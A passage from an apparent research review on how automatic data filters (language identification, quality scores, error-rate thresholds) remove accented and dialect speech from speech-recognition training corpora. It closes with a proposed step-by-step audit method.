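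*MOSEL* (2024) is one of the few papers to report what such a check removes. Whisper labelled 77.1% of about 9,000 hours of supposedly Maltese parliamentary audio as Maltese. The other labels were mostly right, but some clips labelled Italian or Arabic were Maltese. The researchers still removed all the audio not labelled Maltese, about 23% of the hours, for their experiments with simple filters.

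### Accented speech gets the wrong label

Apple researchers encountered the accent problem while building dictation software that switches between a user's languages. In *Improving Language Identification for Multilingual Speakers* (2020), Titus, Silovsky and colleagues report that when their model had to choose between Indian English and Hindi for people who used both, it recognized the English in only 38% of trials, which is worse than guessing. This failure was not visible in the model's average accuracy of 92.9%, which was weighted by how many people used each pair or group of languages. Treating Indian English as a separate class during training raised the 38% to 66% and left the average almost unchanged.

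*Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech* (Kukk and Alumäe, 2022) allows a fairer comparison because its native and non-native speakers of Estonian come from the same studio corpus. The paper's best model based on sound alone identified 99.6% of the native clips as Estonian but 51.8% of the non-native ones. Accuracy fell steadily with speakers' ratings of their own Estonian, which suggests that stronger accents cause more errors.

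In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used type of model, trained on VoxLingua107. It correctly identified the language of 93.4% of mainstream German clips but only 61.3% of German clips with a foreign accent. For French, the figures were 97.5% and 80.1%. The wrong labels were often the speaker's native language or a related one. Dutch, for example, accounted for 82.6% of the model's errors on Dutch-accented English.

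The largest losses come from an October 2026 study. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, tested language identifiers from Meta's MMS project on English recordings of non-native speakers. The version with the longest list of languages labelled these shares of the clips as English:

| Corpus | Speakers | Clips | Labelled English |
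|---|---|---|---|
| Svarah | from India and neighbouring language areas | 3,035 | 14% |
| L2-ARCTIC | six native languages, including Spanish and Hindi | 2,250 | 57% |
| ALLSSTAR | 17 native languages, including Cantonese and Turkish | 3,214 | 93% |

An English-only filter based on this model would have discarded 86% of the Svarah clips. The four versions with shorter language lists showed similar trends, even though a shorter list contains fewer possible wrong answers.

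Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between the corpora to accent strength, which they estimated from Whisper's uncertainty about the words. This uncertainty was highest on Svarah and lowest on ALLSSTAR. Noise and unusual vocabulary also increase a recognizer's uncertainty, so this measure doesn't isolate accent.

None of these experiments filtered a training corpus. Bafna and Wiesner cut much of their audio into six-second clips, whereas corpus builders may label longer stretches, whose language is easier to identify. Real pipelines may therefore lose less accented speech than these figures suggest. Any losses add to those from an error threshold, since retention rates multiply.

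### What happens when the speech is out of order?

Bafna and Wiesner wanted to know why the models confuse accent with language. They cut recordings longer than ten seconds into short pieces and put the pieces in reverse order. When the pieces are a quarter of a second long, about the length of a syllable, hardly any words survive but most of the vowels and consonants do, so a model that relied on words should fail to identify the language.

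ECAPA-TDNN lost only 4.4% of its accuracy on English with accents from outside the United States, and an MMS model lost 5.6%. With pieces of one second or more, neither changed by much more than 1%. The models can evidently identify a language from short stretches of sound, without words, and a foreign accent changes those sounds. A Dutch speaker's English has English words but many Dutch sounds, so a model that relies mostly on sounds may label it Dutch.

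A third model, GEO, was first trained to predict where speakers come from. It lost 37% of its accuracy when speech was reordered in quarter-second pieces, and it was the best of the three on accented speech in its normal order. This fits the explanation, but the models also differ in their training, and three models are too few to separate the causes.

The paper's title also overstates its results. ECAPA-TDNN still labelled more than half of the accented English correctly, averaged over accents, and it was more accurate on longer stretches of speech. It must therefore combine some evidence from across a clip, even if the order of that evidence has little effect.

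### Three repairs

One remedy is to split a recording into chunks, label each chunk, and use the most common label. Bafna and Wiesner tried this on English with accents from outside the United States, using one collection of conversations and another in which everyone reads the same text. The table gives accuracy (%) with long and short chunks.

| Model | Conversation, 8 s | Conversation, 2 s | Same text, 8 s | Same text, 2 s |
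|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 65.1 | 51.5 | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| MMS | 66.0 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| GEO | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 96.2 |

Chunking helps GEO, possibly because short chunks stop the model from relying on long sequences it has learned that are typical of common accents. But chunking makes ECAPA-TDNN considerably worse, so builders would have to test it on their own model before using it.

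Another remedy gives the model information about the order of the sounds. Bafna and Wiesner used a program that transcribes speech in any language into phonetic symbols, and trained a second network to guess the language from the sequence of symbols. They combined this network with ECAPA-TDNN, either by averaging the two models' probabilities or by training a joint classifier. The accuracies (%) below give each language or accent equal weight.

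| Model | Standard speech, 102 languages | Accented English, conversation | Accented English, Common Voice | Accented German and French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN alone | 89.5 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 68.4 |
| Symbol sequence alone | 52.5 | 45.2 | 67.3 | 51.6 |
| Averaged | 89.5 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Trained jointly | 86.4 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 76.0 |

Joint training gains the most on accents but costs three points on standard speech. Simple averaging costs nothing there and still helps.

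Kukk and Alumäe had earlier added sequence information by running an English and an Estonian recognizer on every clip, whatever its language, and using a text classifier to predict the language from four-letter sequences in the output. The recognizers had no fixed vocabulary, so they could transcribe the sounds approximately. Combining this classifier with the sound-based model raised accuracy from 51.8% to 69.5% on non-native Estonian and from 74.6% to 90.5% on non-native English in L2-ARCTIC. Accuracy on native Estonian stayed at about 99.5%.

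Kim and colleagues' method needs neither accented training data nor a new model. They observed that the vectors for non-native English lie between those for native English and those for native speech in the speakers' first languages. They fitted a simple classifier to separate the two native groups, which yields a direction û, a vector of length 1 that points from one group towards the other. Then they removed that direction from the vector x of every clip:

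x′ = x − (û · x) û

The product û · x measures how far x extends along the direction û. For example, if û = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2û from x gives the corrected vector (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along û. The original final layer then labels the corrected vector.

Removing this direction raised the share of clips labelled English by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and by 17 to 24 on L2-ARCTIC across the five MMS models. The share hardly changed on ALLSSTAR, where the models had mislabelled few clips to begin with. Removing random directions didn't help. Accuracy on native speech in English and the other languages barely changed, presumably because the rest of the vector still distinguishes them. A filter needs that accuracy to keep rejecting audio that really is in another language.

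The method has been tested only with English as the target language. Kim and colleagues also matched the reference languages to their speakers' first languages, which corpus builders seldom know for web audio.

### From foreign accents to dialects

These results don't carry over directly to the farmer, who has no other first language for a model to detect. Her northern English may still resemble Scots, which VoxLingua107 includes as a separate language with only three hours of training data. If a model labelled her speech as Scots, it would fail an English-only check. This is an inference from the list of labels, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

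A few results concern native speakers. In a corpus that Kukk and Alumäe classed as native English, their model correctly identified the language of 35% of the clips from one speaker with a distinctive Indian accent and all the clips from a speaker without marked features. Bafna and Wiesner report that their jointly trained model also did better on average with native minority accents, such as Algerian French and Mexican Spanish, though not with Italian ones. These are hints that the problem extends to regional varieties, but there are too few to show how large it is.

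### Speech-quality scores

Engineers traditionally judge sound quality by asking people to rate clips from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. Neural quality predictors estimate this score from the audio alone. *DNSMOS* (2020) describes a predictor of the same name for evaluating noise-removal software, while UTMOS predicts how natural synthetic speech sounds. Neither needs a transcript, so corpus builders can run them on any recording.

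*Identity-Faithful Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with REAL-2MIX and VOXBLINK2-AVSE* (2026) filters web video for a system that isolates one person's voice from a mixture, keeping clips with an overall DNSMOS quality score of at least 3.3. According to the paper, a much higher threshold would favour studio-like recordings and sharply reduce the number of different speakers.

A threshold of this kind is unfair to accented speakers if the predictor mistakes an accent for poor sound. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, using real recordings of Japanese people speaking English. UTMOS tended to give lower scores to speakers whom native listeners had rated as less proficient in English (correlation 0.42). The Japanese recordings were noisier than the American ones, so the researchers cleaned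 both sets with speech-restoration software. The correlation rose to 0.55, which makes noise an unlikely explanation.

DNSMOS behaved differently from UTMOS. Before cleaning, it gave the Japanese speakers an average score of 3.16 and the Americans 3.26. After cleaning, the scores were 3.30 and 3.34, so most of the small gap probably came from the recording conditions. A third predictor, SSL-MOS, favored American speakers overall but gave higher scores to the less proficient Japanese speakers. Accent bias therefore depends on the predictor, and a finding about UTMOS may not apply to a filter that uses DNSMOS.

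Some of the bias may come from the people whose ratings are used to train the predictors. Onda and colleagues asked 320 listeners to rate the cleaned and reprocessed speech. English-speaking listeners rated the naturalness of the cleaned clips at 4.28 for the American speakers and 2.75 for the Japanese speakers, although all of the speakers were real people. Japanese listeners gave 4.23 and 3.33. The gap was smaller, but still present, when listeners rated how human-like the speech sounded. Onda and colleagues warn that predictors used to select training data may unintentionally favour native accents.

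Other studies of bias in speech quality mostly ask different questions:

- Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, found that men give higher ratings than women and that a predictor trained on everyone's average came closer to the men's ratings. This concerns the listeners' gender, not the speakers' accents.
- Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* *Codecs*, measured how much compression damages speech. Telephone compression damaged women's voices more than men's, and some neural methods did worse on Dutch, English and German than on Romance languages. The speaker's US dialect region made no meaningful difference. But the study compared each recording with its own compressed copy, so it can't show whether a predictor scores uncompressed dialect speech too low.
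- For DNSMOS, the original model's ranking of clips agreed less well with human ratings on non-English speech (0.67) and tonal languages (0.51) than on English (0.78). Retrained versions narrowed these differences. Weaker agreement makes a filter less reliable for a language, but doesn't by itself mean lower scores.

None of these studies tests whether a quality predictor rejects more dialect speech than standard speech of equal sound quality, and no published study appears to have done so. *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects* (2025) uses scores from a quality predictor called NISQA to describe recordings of Bengali dialects, but doesn't check the scores for bias.

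Researchers could begin with the data from *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), which includes human ratings and UTMOS scores for speakers with ten English accents, including Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish. Listeners who shared a speaker's accent did not rate real recordings as significantly more natural than other listeners did, though 19 of the 25 listeners were American. The published comparison of UTMOS with human ratings combines all the accents. UTMOS ranked whole speech-synthesis systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation for single clips was 0.65. Because a corpus filter judges single clips, a filter using UTMOS would make many mistakes even without an accent bias.

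### Speech detection

Voice-activity detection separates speech in a recording from everything else, such as silence, music or traffic. A typical detector estimates the probability of speech for each fraction of a second, and software keeps the stretches where that probability is above a threshold. Koluguri and colleagues used a detector called Silero and kept an extra 0.4 seconds around the detected speech. This reduced the number of cut-off transcripts, and Whisper's output contained less made-up text because the long silences had been removed.

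If a speech detector misses quiet speech, that speech is left out of the corpus before any other filter runs. If it cuts off only the beginning of a sentence, the caption contains words that are missing from the audio, and a later filter may reject the segment for exceeding an error threshold. There appears to be no published test of whether either error is more common with particular accents or dialects. Accent probably matters less here than in language identification, because the detector only has to distinguish speech from other sounds. Background noise and distance from the microphone are more likely causes of missed speech.

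## Does filtering make recognition of dialects worse?

Filtering out some of a dialect's recordings doesn't necessarily make a recognizer worse at that dialect. Wrong captions harm recognition in every variety, so dialect speakers may gain more from more accurate captions than they lose from the discarded recordings. Researchers can test this by training recognizers on the same pool with different filters and comparing the results. Several teams have done this, but most report only averages over all speakers.

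### Eleven settings for a Japanese filter

In *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, Kohei Matsuura and Masato Mimura of the Japanese company NTT trained a recognizer on 90,000 hours of captioned web audio and used it to calculate a character error rate (CER) for every clip. They then continued training it on the clips with a CER at or below a set threshold. They tested ten thresholds, from 0% (exact matches only) to 90%, and compared them with using no filter.

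Matsuura and Mimura tested the models on lectures and interviews, on sentences read aloud by volunteers, and on monologues recorded in noisy places such as cafés and roadsides. The best threshold was between 20% and 40% for all three kinds of speech, and filtering lowered the CER by up to 6.4% of its value. At thresholds of 10% or below, the gain was small, even though the remaining captions were the most accurate. The pattern persisted when they trained the models further on hand-transcribed lectures, interviews and read-aloud sentences.

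They attribute this to a trade-off between accurate text and varied speech. One of their later experiments supports their warning about removing hard samples, at least for noise. They took a filtered model with a CER of about 37% on the noisy monologues and trained it further on 500,000 similar-sounding clips. The CER fell to 35.3% when the clips came from below the 30% threshold, but rose to 37.9% when only exact matches were used. A recognizer seldom transcribes a clip perfectly in heavy noise, so the exact matches probably included little speech like the monologues.

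Recognition of an unfamiliar dialect could worsen in the same way, but Matsuura and Mimura didn't test any dialects separately. Their model had also trained on the whole pool about three times before filtering, so it had already learned from the speech that the filter later removed. If developers filter before any training, the model never learns from that speech, and a strict threshold might worsen recognition more than it did here.

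### Filtered web audio and African American speech

The English filter that Ngo and colleagues tested had a much larger effect, nearly halving a small model's average word error rate (WER). It discarded whole captions with a WER above 50% against a machine transcript, and single segments with a WER above 70%.

A simpler rule achieved most of this gain. When Ngo and colleagues instead removed captions in which a line repeats the one before it, the WER fell from 37.2% to 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the filter. They lost 39.9% of the hours this way, instead of 54.8%. Also removing captions written mostly in capitals lowered the WER to 21.9%. Neither rule depends on how well a recognizer transcribes the speaker, so builders may be able to get much of the benefit of filtering without the risk of excluding dialect speech.

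One of the 14 test sets behind these averages is CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers. Ngo and colleagues give no CORAAL score for a model trained without the filter, and the average can't replace one because CORAAL makes up only a fourteenth of it. A ten-point increase on CORAAL would have raised the average by only 0.7 points.

They do compare their finished models, called OLMoASR, with Whisper models of the same size. The table gives the WER (%) on CORAAL.

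| Model size | OLMoASR, short clips | Whisper, short clips | OLMoASR, long recordings | Whisper, long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 25.7 | 23.9 | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| Base | 21.5 | 22.6 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Small | 19.6 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| Medium | 18.7 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 20.6 |
| Large (OLMoASR v2, Whisper v1) | 18.1 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 20.4 |

People made the final decisions in Whisper's filtering, so it was less likely to remove speech just because a recognizer did badly on it. If OLMoASR's automatic filter had removed a lot of African American speech, its models might do worse than Whisper on CORAAL. The models show no consistent difference on short clips, but on long recordings all the OLMoASR models except the smallest do worse than Whisper, by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

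The larger OLMoASR models are slightly behind Whisper on long recordings overall, which explains part of that gap. But at every size, OLMoASR compares less well with Whisper on CORAAL than on the average of the seven long test sets. The base model, for example, beats Whisper by 0.3 points on average but loses by 0.9 on CORAAL. A filter that removed African American speech could produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the two training corpora, and the pattern doesn't appear on the short clips.

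### The same filter in English and Arabic

Builders can also set a threshold for pseudo-labels if they have human transcripts to compare them with. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) did this in *Distil-Whisper* to train a smaller, faster copy of Whisper (the student). Whisper transcribed about 21,000 hours of speech from existing corpora. The researchers discarded every sample where Whisper's text differed too much from the human transcript, and trained the student on Whisper's text for the rest. They tried seven thresholds. The last two columns of the table give the student's WER on speech from the corpora used in training and on speech from other corpora.

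| Threshold | Samples removed | WER, same corpora | WER, other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 32.0% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

On the other corpora, removing the worst 6% of samples lowered the WER by 1.6 points, and removing another 54% lowered it by only 0.2. Gandhi and colleagues chose the 10% threshold, although they note that strict thresholds keep only the easiest samples and suspect that looser ones would have done better with longer training.

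The study reports no results by dialect, and its method could hide some of the harm from filtering. The part of the student model that processes sound was copied from Whisper and kept unchanged during training, so the student couldn't lose Whisper's existing ability to process unusual pronunciation, no matter how little of that speech was left in the corpus.

*To Distill or Not to Distill?* (Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed, 2024) applied the same filter to Arabic and tested the student models on dialects. The training pool was about 100 hours of speech, sampled at random from seven collections. For the tests, native speakers transcribed television series in the Algerian, Jordanian, Palestinian, Emirati and Yemeni dialects. The table compares the average WER (%) on these dialects with the average on three test sets that are wholly or mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. It leaves out the paper's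 own average for standard Arabic because that average also includes Egyptian and Moroccan speech.

| Threshold | Clips removed | Larger student, standard | Larger student, dialects | Smaller student, standard | Smaller student, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.8% | 21.8 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 77.2 |
| 20% | 74.7% | 17.4 | 60.7 | 23.6 | 69.1 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 21.7 | 66.9 | 25.3 | 71.4 |
| 80% | 28.0% | 18.0 | 61.1 | 22.3 | 66.3 |
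| None | 0% | 19.6 | 65.8 | 22.2 | 71.2 |

Tightening the threshold from 20% to 10% made both students worse. WER on the dialects rose by 4.9 points for the larger student and 8.1 for the smaller one, and WER on standard Arabic rose by 4.4 and 9.6. The strictest filter did about as much harm to standard Arabic as to the dialects. It left only about 17 hours of speech, which is very little for any variety.

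The loosest filter, with a threshold of 80%, helped the dialects more than Standard Arabic. Compared with no filter, it lowered the WER on the dialects by almost five points for both students. On Standard Arabic, the WER fell by 1.6 points for the larger student and did not improve for the smaller one. The larger student's WER fell from 87.3% to 79.5% on Algerian speech and from 90.5% to 78.9% on a separate Moroccan test set.

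The likely reason is that Whisper transcribes these dialects badly. The version that supplied the pseudo-labels had a WER of 106% on the Algerian test and 99% on the Moroccan one. Waheed and colleagues found that Whisper models sometimes translated dialect into standard Arabic, or wrote "subscribe to the channel" when the speaker had said something else. Removing such transcripts helps the student model, even if the dialect audio is removed with them.

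### How far can the Arabic results be trusted?

At the 40% threshold, both student models did worse than at 20% or 80%, on the dialects and on standard Arabic alike. There is no obvious reason why a medium threshold should be worse than both a stricter and a looser one. If the dip is due to chance, other differences of about five points might be too, including the benefit of the 80% filter.

A follow-up, *uDistil-Whisper* (Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues, 2024), mainly tests filters that need no human transcripts, but it also compares the larger student with and without the 80% filter on a bigger collection covering eight dialects. The filter lowered average WER only from 72.5% to 71.5%, though it helped more with Algerian (93.2% to 86.6%) and Mauritanian (95.3% to 89.2%). On Moroccan, Jordanian, Palestinian and Yemeni speech, the filtered student's WER was 1.0 to 2.9 points higher. The first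 study's dialect recordings are an early part of this collection, so even the direction of the smaller effects depends on which recordings are tested.

Neither study reports how much of each dialect was in the training pool or how much of it the thresholds removed. If the pool contained no Jordanian speech, the filter can't have removed any. Egyptian is a better case because one of the seven collections in the pool is mostly Egyptian. When the threshold went from 20% to 10%, the WER on Egyptian speech rose from 44.8% to 53.2% for the larger student and from 55.5% to 68.3% for the smaller one. These increases are three to four points larger than those for standard Arabic, though proportionally smaller. This is weak evidence that a strict filter can hurt recognition of a dialect more than recognition of the standard language.

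The researchers also trained on Whisper's transcripts, so it made sense to drop clips that Whisper transcribed badly. But every clip in the pool also had a human transcript, which they needed to calculate Whisper's error rate. Builders who trained on the human transcripts would often have had the correct text for clips that Whisper got wrong. For captioned speech, filtering could therefore stop improving recognition of Algerian but still remove Algerian audio.

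### When unfiltered pseudo-labels help and when they hurt

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about pseudo-labels, which are transcripts produced by a model. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted a recognizer that transcribes speech as it comes in. They trained a second model on hand-transcribed recordings of the same kind of speech, then had it transcribe more audio. They ranked its transcripts by the model's confidence and trained the live recognizer on the top 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, along with the hand-transcribed speech.

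Every cut made the recognizer slightly worse. On company earnings calls, the WER was 6.92% with the top quarter of the pseudo-labels and 6.63% with all of them. On a second collection of earnings calls, from companies in seven regions of the English-speaking world, it was 11.99% with the top quarter and 11.76% with all of them. Each figure is the average of five training runs, which varied little. The second collection probably contains many accents, but the results aren't broken down by region.

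Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, wanted to improve recognition of Indian-accented English. They trained several recognizers on 30,000 sentences with either human transcripts or unfiltered machine-generated ones (pseudo-labels), or on a small filtered selection. Their filter generates many slightly different transcripts of each sentence. It keeps one if it is clearly better than the original, judged by its estimated error rate and by how well its meaning matches the audio. The table gives the WER (%) for two older recognizers.

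| Training text | CRDNN | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.90 | 12.03 |
| 30,000 unfiltered pseudo-labels | 30.11 | 12.52 |
| About 1,500 to 1,750 filtered pseudo-labels | 12.70 | 10.91 |
| 30,000 human transcripts | 9.10 | 10.45 |

Training CRDNN on unfiltered pseudo-labels (machine-generated transcripts) doubled its word error rate, while training it on a filtered set about 6% as large lowered the rate. The filter therefore helped speakers with Indian accents even though it discarded nearly all of the speech. Human transcripts of the full set helped even more, so the discarded audio was useful and the harm came from the machine-generated transcripts.

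The accuracy of the pseudo-labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. After its extra training, the labelling model in *StreamHear* had a WER of 7.7% on the first collection of calls and 9.6% on the second. CRDNN started at 14.9% on the Indian accents. But the unfiltered labels hardly harmed wav2vec 2.0, which started at 12.0%, not much better than CRDNN. Most of wav2vec 2.0 stayed fixed during training, which may have protected it. The hand-transcribed speech in *StreamHear*'s training mix could have had a similar effect.

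Lei and colleagues also tried a stronger recognizer, Paraformer, and those results mostly agree with *StreamHear*. On Indian accents, the unfiltered pseudo-labels gave a WER of 6.90%, and none of the filtered selections did better. On English from speakers of six other languages, the best selection used about half of the audio and gave a WER of 16.86%, compared with 17.02% for all of it.

Lin and colleagues' results for African accents only partly fit this account. Their confidence filter slightly helped the weakest model and hurt a stronger one, even though both models used machine transcripts from the same source. The amount of wrong text a recognizer can tolerate must therefore depend on the recognizer as well as the text.

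Machine transcripts are worst for the varieties of speech that the labelling model was trained on least. Filtering therefore removes the most speech from these varieties, along with the transcripts that would most harm training.

### What is the lost speech worth?

Experiments that add accented speech give some idea of how filtering it out might affect recognition. Aksënova and colleagues took a recognizer that had already learned general features of speech and added about 45 hours of accented English to its training. Its WER fell from 28.8% to 20.4% on accented speech and stayed the same on ordinary short queries. This suggests that a modest amount of speech can make a large difference to the people who speak that way. However, the added speech was similar to the test recordings, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the recording conditions.

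A filter's effect on dialect recognition may depend on whether it removes a few clips from each speaker or most of the clips from some speakers. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training speech fixed and varied the number of speakers. They tested the recognizers on accents missing from the training data. The table gives the character error rate (%).

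| Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3 | 51.6 | 39.9 |

More speakers helped in all three languages, even though each contributed less. An error threshold tends to remove most of the clips from speakers whom the filtering model transcribes badly, as the binomial example with uneven speakers showed. If it does, the hours left in a dialect understate the loss, because they also come from fewer people.

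More accents, on the other hand, made little difference. Yong and colleagues replaced up to four of 20 American speakers with people from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which hardly affected recognition of non-native English. The Spanish and Mandarin experiments had similar results. But the recognizers were tested on other accents, such as Vietnamese-accented English, and not on Irish English, so the results don't show whether leaving out a dialect harms its own speakers. At most, they suggest that losing one accent does little harm to speakers of another.

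In the same study, Yong and colleagues trained recognizers on a single American speaker. As they increased the audio to as much as 40 hours, the error rate kept falling on American English but stayed at around 20% on non-native accents. More speech in an accent already in the training data is therefore a poor substitute for speech in the missing accents, at least when it all comes from one speaker.

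Keeping equal amounts of each dialect doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023), recognizers trained on balanced amounts of three dialects of Irish did best on speakers from Munster and considerably worse on speakers from Ulster. Poor accuracy on a dialect therefore doesn't prove that a filter removed that dialect from the training corpus.

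### The missing comparison

The case that filtering harms dialects still depends on combining results from separate experiments. The Japanese results on noisy speech show that selecting only the best-recognized clips can make recognition worse. But filtering also removes incorrect transcripts, and the Arabic and Indian-accent experiments show that this can help the speakers who lose the most audio.

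A direct test would start with a pool in which the speakers' dialects are known and the captions are correct. Researchers would train one recognizer on the filtered pool and another on a random selection with the same number of hours, then compare the two on each dialect. Without the random selection, they couldn't tell whether recognition of a dialect got worse because of which speech the filter chose or because there was less training data. The Arabic studies come closest to such a test, but they lack the random selection and don't report what the filter removed from each dialect. Their results make it likely that very strict thresholds harm recognition for both standard and dialect speakers, but don't establish that dialect speakers suffer more.

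## Why does the loss go unnoticed, and how can it be measured?

To test what filtering does to a dialect, someone first has to count how many recordings the filter removes from each group of speakers. Corpus builders could do this with tools they already have, but they seldom do, partly because they don't know who the speakers are and partly because the figures they usually report don't show that anything is missing.

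### Counting hours instead of speakers

The farmer's daughter doesn't label her video "northern English dialect", so builders can't look up how many northern speakers their filter rejected. Even among corpora made for testing recognizers, many of the most prominent record too little about their speakers or label them unreliably, according to *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

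Size in hours is much easier to measure than diversity, but it is a poor guide to it. Metzger and colleagues note that corpus descriptions tend to lead with size, on the unstated assumption that a large enough collection will be diverse. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speech, has 1,800 transcribed hours, but only 29 of them are English with a non-native accent. The total can also hide a loss, because if a filter removes 300 hours of dialect speech and the builders collect 300 more hours of standard speech, the corpus is as large as before.

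Companies disclose even less about the recognizers they sell. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, found no detailed documentation from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though privacy notices and academic papers suggest that the training data include customers' recordings. Even a perfect sample of customers would underrepresent people who rarely use such products. Markl and McNulty argue that choosing speech for a corpus amounts to setting a language policy, even if nobody intends it, because the choice affects which speakers the recognizer will work for. Their argument also applies when an error threshold determines which recordings are kept.

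### What the standard tests cover

Developers might still notice the loss when they test the finished recognizer. But the average word error rate (WER) can hide it, so they would need a separate WER for each group of speakers.

Metzger and colleagues checked how often developers test for accents. The 16 recognizers in their study belong to ten model families, whose technical reports describe 61 evaluations on English speech, counting each test set once per family. Only 12 of the 61 used a test set designed with accents in mind. Four families had no such evaluations: Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual ASR.

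The count depends on which test sets qualify. Metzger and colleagues' list leaves out CORAAL, the interviews with African American speakers that OpenAI used to test Whisper. Including it would raise the total from 12 to 13. But some of the 12 evaluations are narrow. OWSM and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio were each tested for accents only on recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which can't be used to measure how well a recognizer handles dialect grammar.

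### Test sets are filtered too

Developers tested six of the ten families on LibriSpeech, whose harder test set leaves out the quarter of speakers that an older recognizer transcribed worst. A recognizer could fail completely on speakers like these without changing its LibriSpeech score.

Researchers who study accents also exclude recordings. Metzger and colleagues considered 39 collections and used four. They rejected some because the accents weren't labelled, and others because random samples contained too many noisy, unintelligible recordings. In one of the four, ALLSSTAR, they automatically removed every utterance on which all the recognizers had a WER above 100%, to catch recordings that didn't match their text. The rule is cautious, and most of what it removed was probably mismatched. But it would also remove a correctly transcribed utterance if every recognizer did that badly on it,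 and they don't report how many utterances they removed.

*Responsible Benchmarking* analyses Fair-speech, a corpus of 593 paid speakers giving voice commands, and drops speakers and utterances whose word error rate is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the mean were 15% and the standard deviation 15 points, for example, the cutoff would be 60%. This exclusion is meant to stop one unusual voice from distorting the result for a small group. However, it may also remove the speaker with the strongest dialect, which would make the recognizer look fairer than it is.

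The same study drops recordings in which the speech has less than ten times the power of the noise (10 decibels), although it notes that poorer speakers in Fair-speech are more likely to have such recordings. It still found that recognizers did worse on Black speakers, but the exclusions may have made that gap smaller. Reporting the results with and without the excluded recordings would show whether they did.

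### A text corpus whose losses were counted

Researchers have already done this kind of count for written text. C4 is a large collection of web pages used to train language models. Its builders removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions. They estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity.

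| Most likely variety | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A later study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check using the same dialect model. It found 447,032 African American English pages in the unfiltered version of the corpus and 280,604 in the filtered one, a loss of 37%. That is somewhat below the original 42%, but still far above the loss of about 8% for the corpus as a whole.

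The dialect labels are a bigger problem. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to judge a sample of the pages. The speakers found recognizable features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the pages that the model gave a 50–60% probability of being African American English, and in 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many pages were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. So the 42% is the removal rate for pages that the model labelled African American English, many of which weren't.

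C4's filter was a word list, but Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to text labelled African American English than to text labelled White mainstream English. This doesn't show what a speech filter would do, since none of the 16 processes audio. The method does carry over to speech if builders keep a list of what they reject, just as the C4 comparison needed the unfiltered version of the corpus.

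### An audit, step by step

An audit of a speech filter can avoid guessing at dialects by using recordings for which they are known.

1. **Choose the test recordings.** They need dialect labels and transcripts that people have checked, and the filtering model must not have been trained on them. The transcripts should be spelled the way captions in the training pool are, because a difference in spelling can be enough to fail a clip.
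2. **Run the filter unchanged.** This includes language identification, speech detection and the cutting of audio into segments, with the same thresholds as for the real corpus. The software should log which step rejected each clip.
3. **Calculate the retention rate.** Do this for each speaker first, and then average the speakers in each group.
4. **Add a confidence interval.** One way is to draw speakers at random from the group, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
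5. **Match the groups on noise.** Clip length and type of speech should be similar too.
6. **Ask speakers of the dialect to judge a random sample of the rejected clips.**

Suitable recordings exist for many languages. *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines 30 public sources that include dialect information. One of them, KeSpeech, has 27,237 speakers and covers eight varieties of Mandarin.

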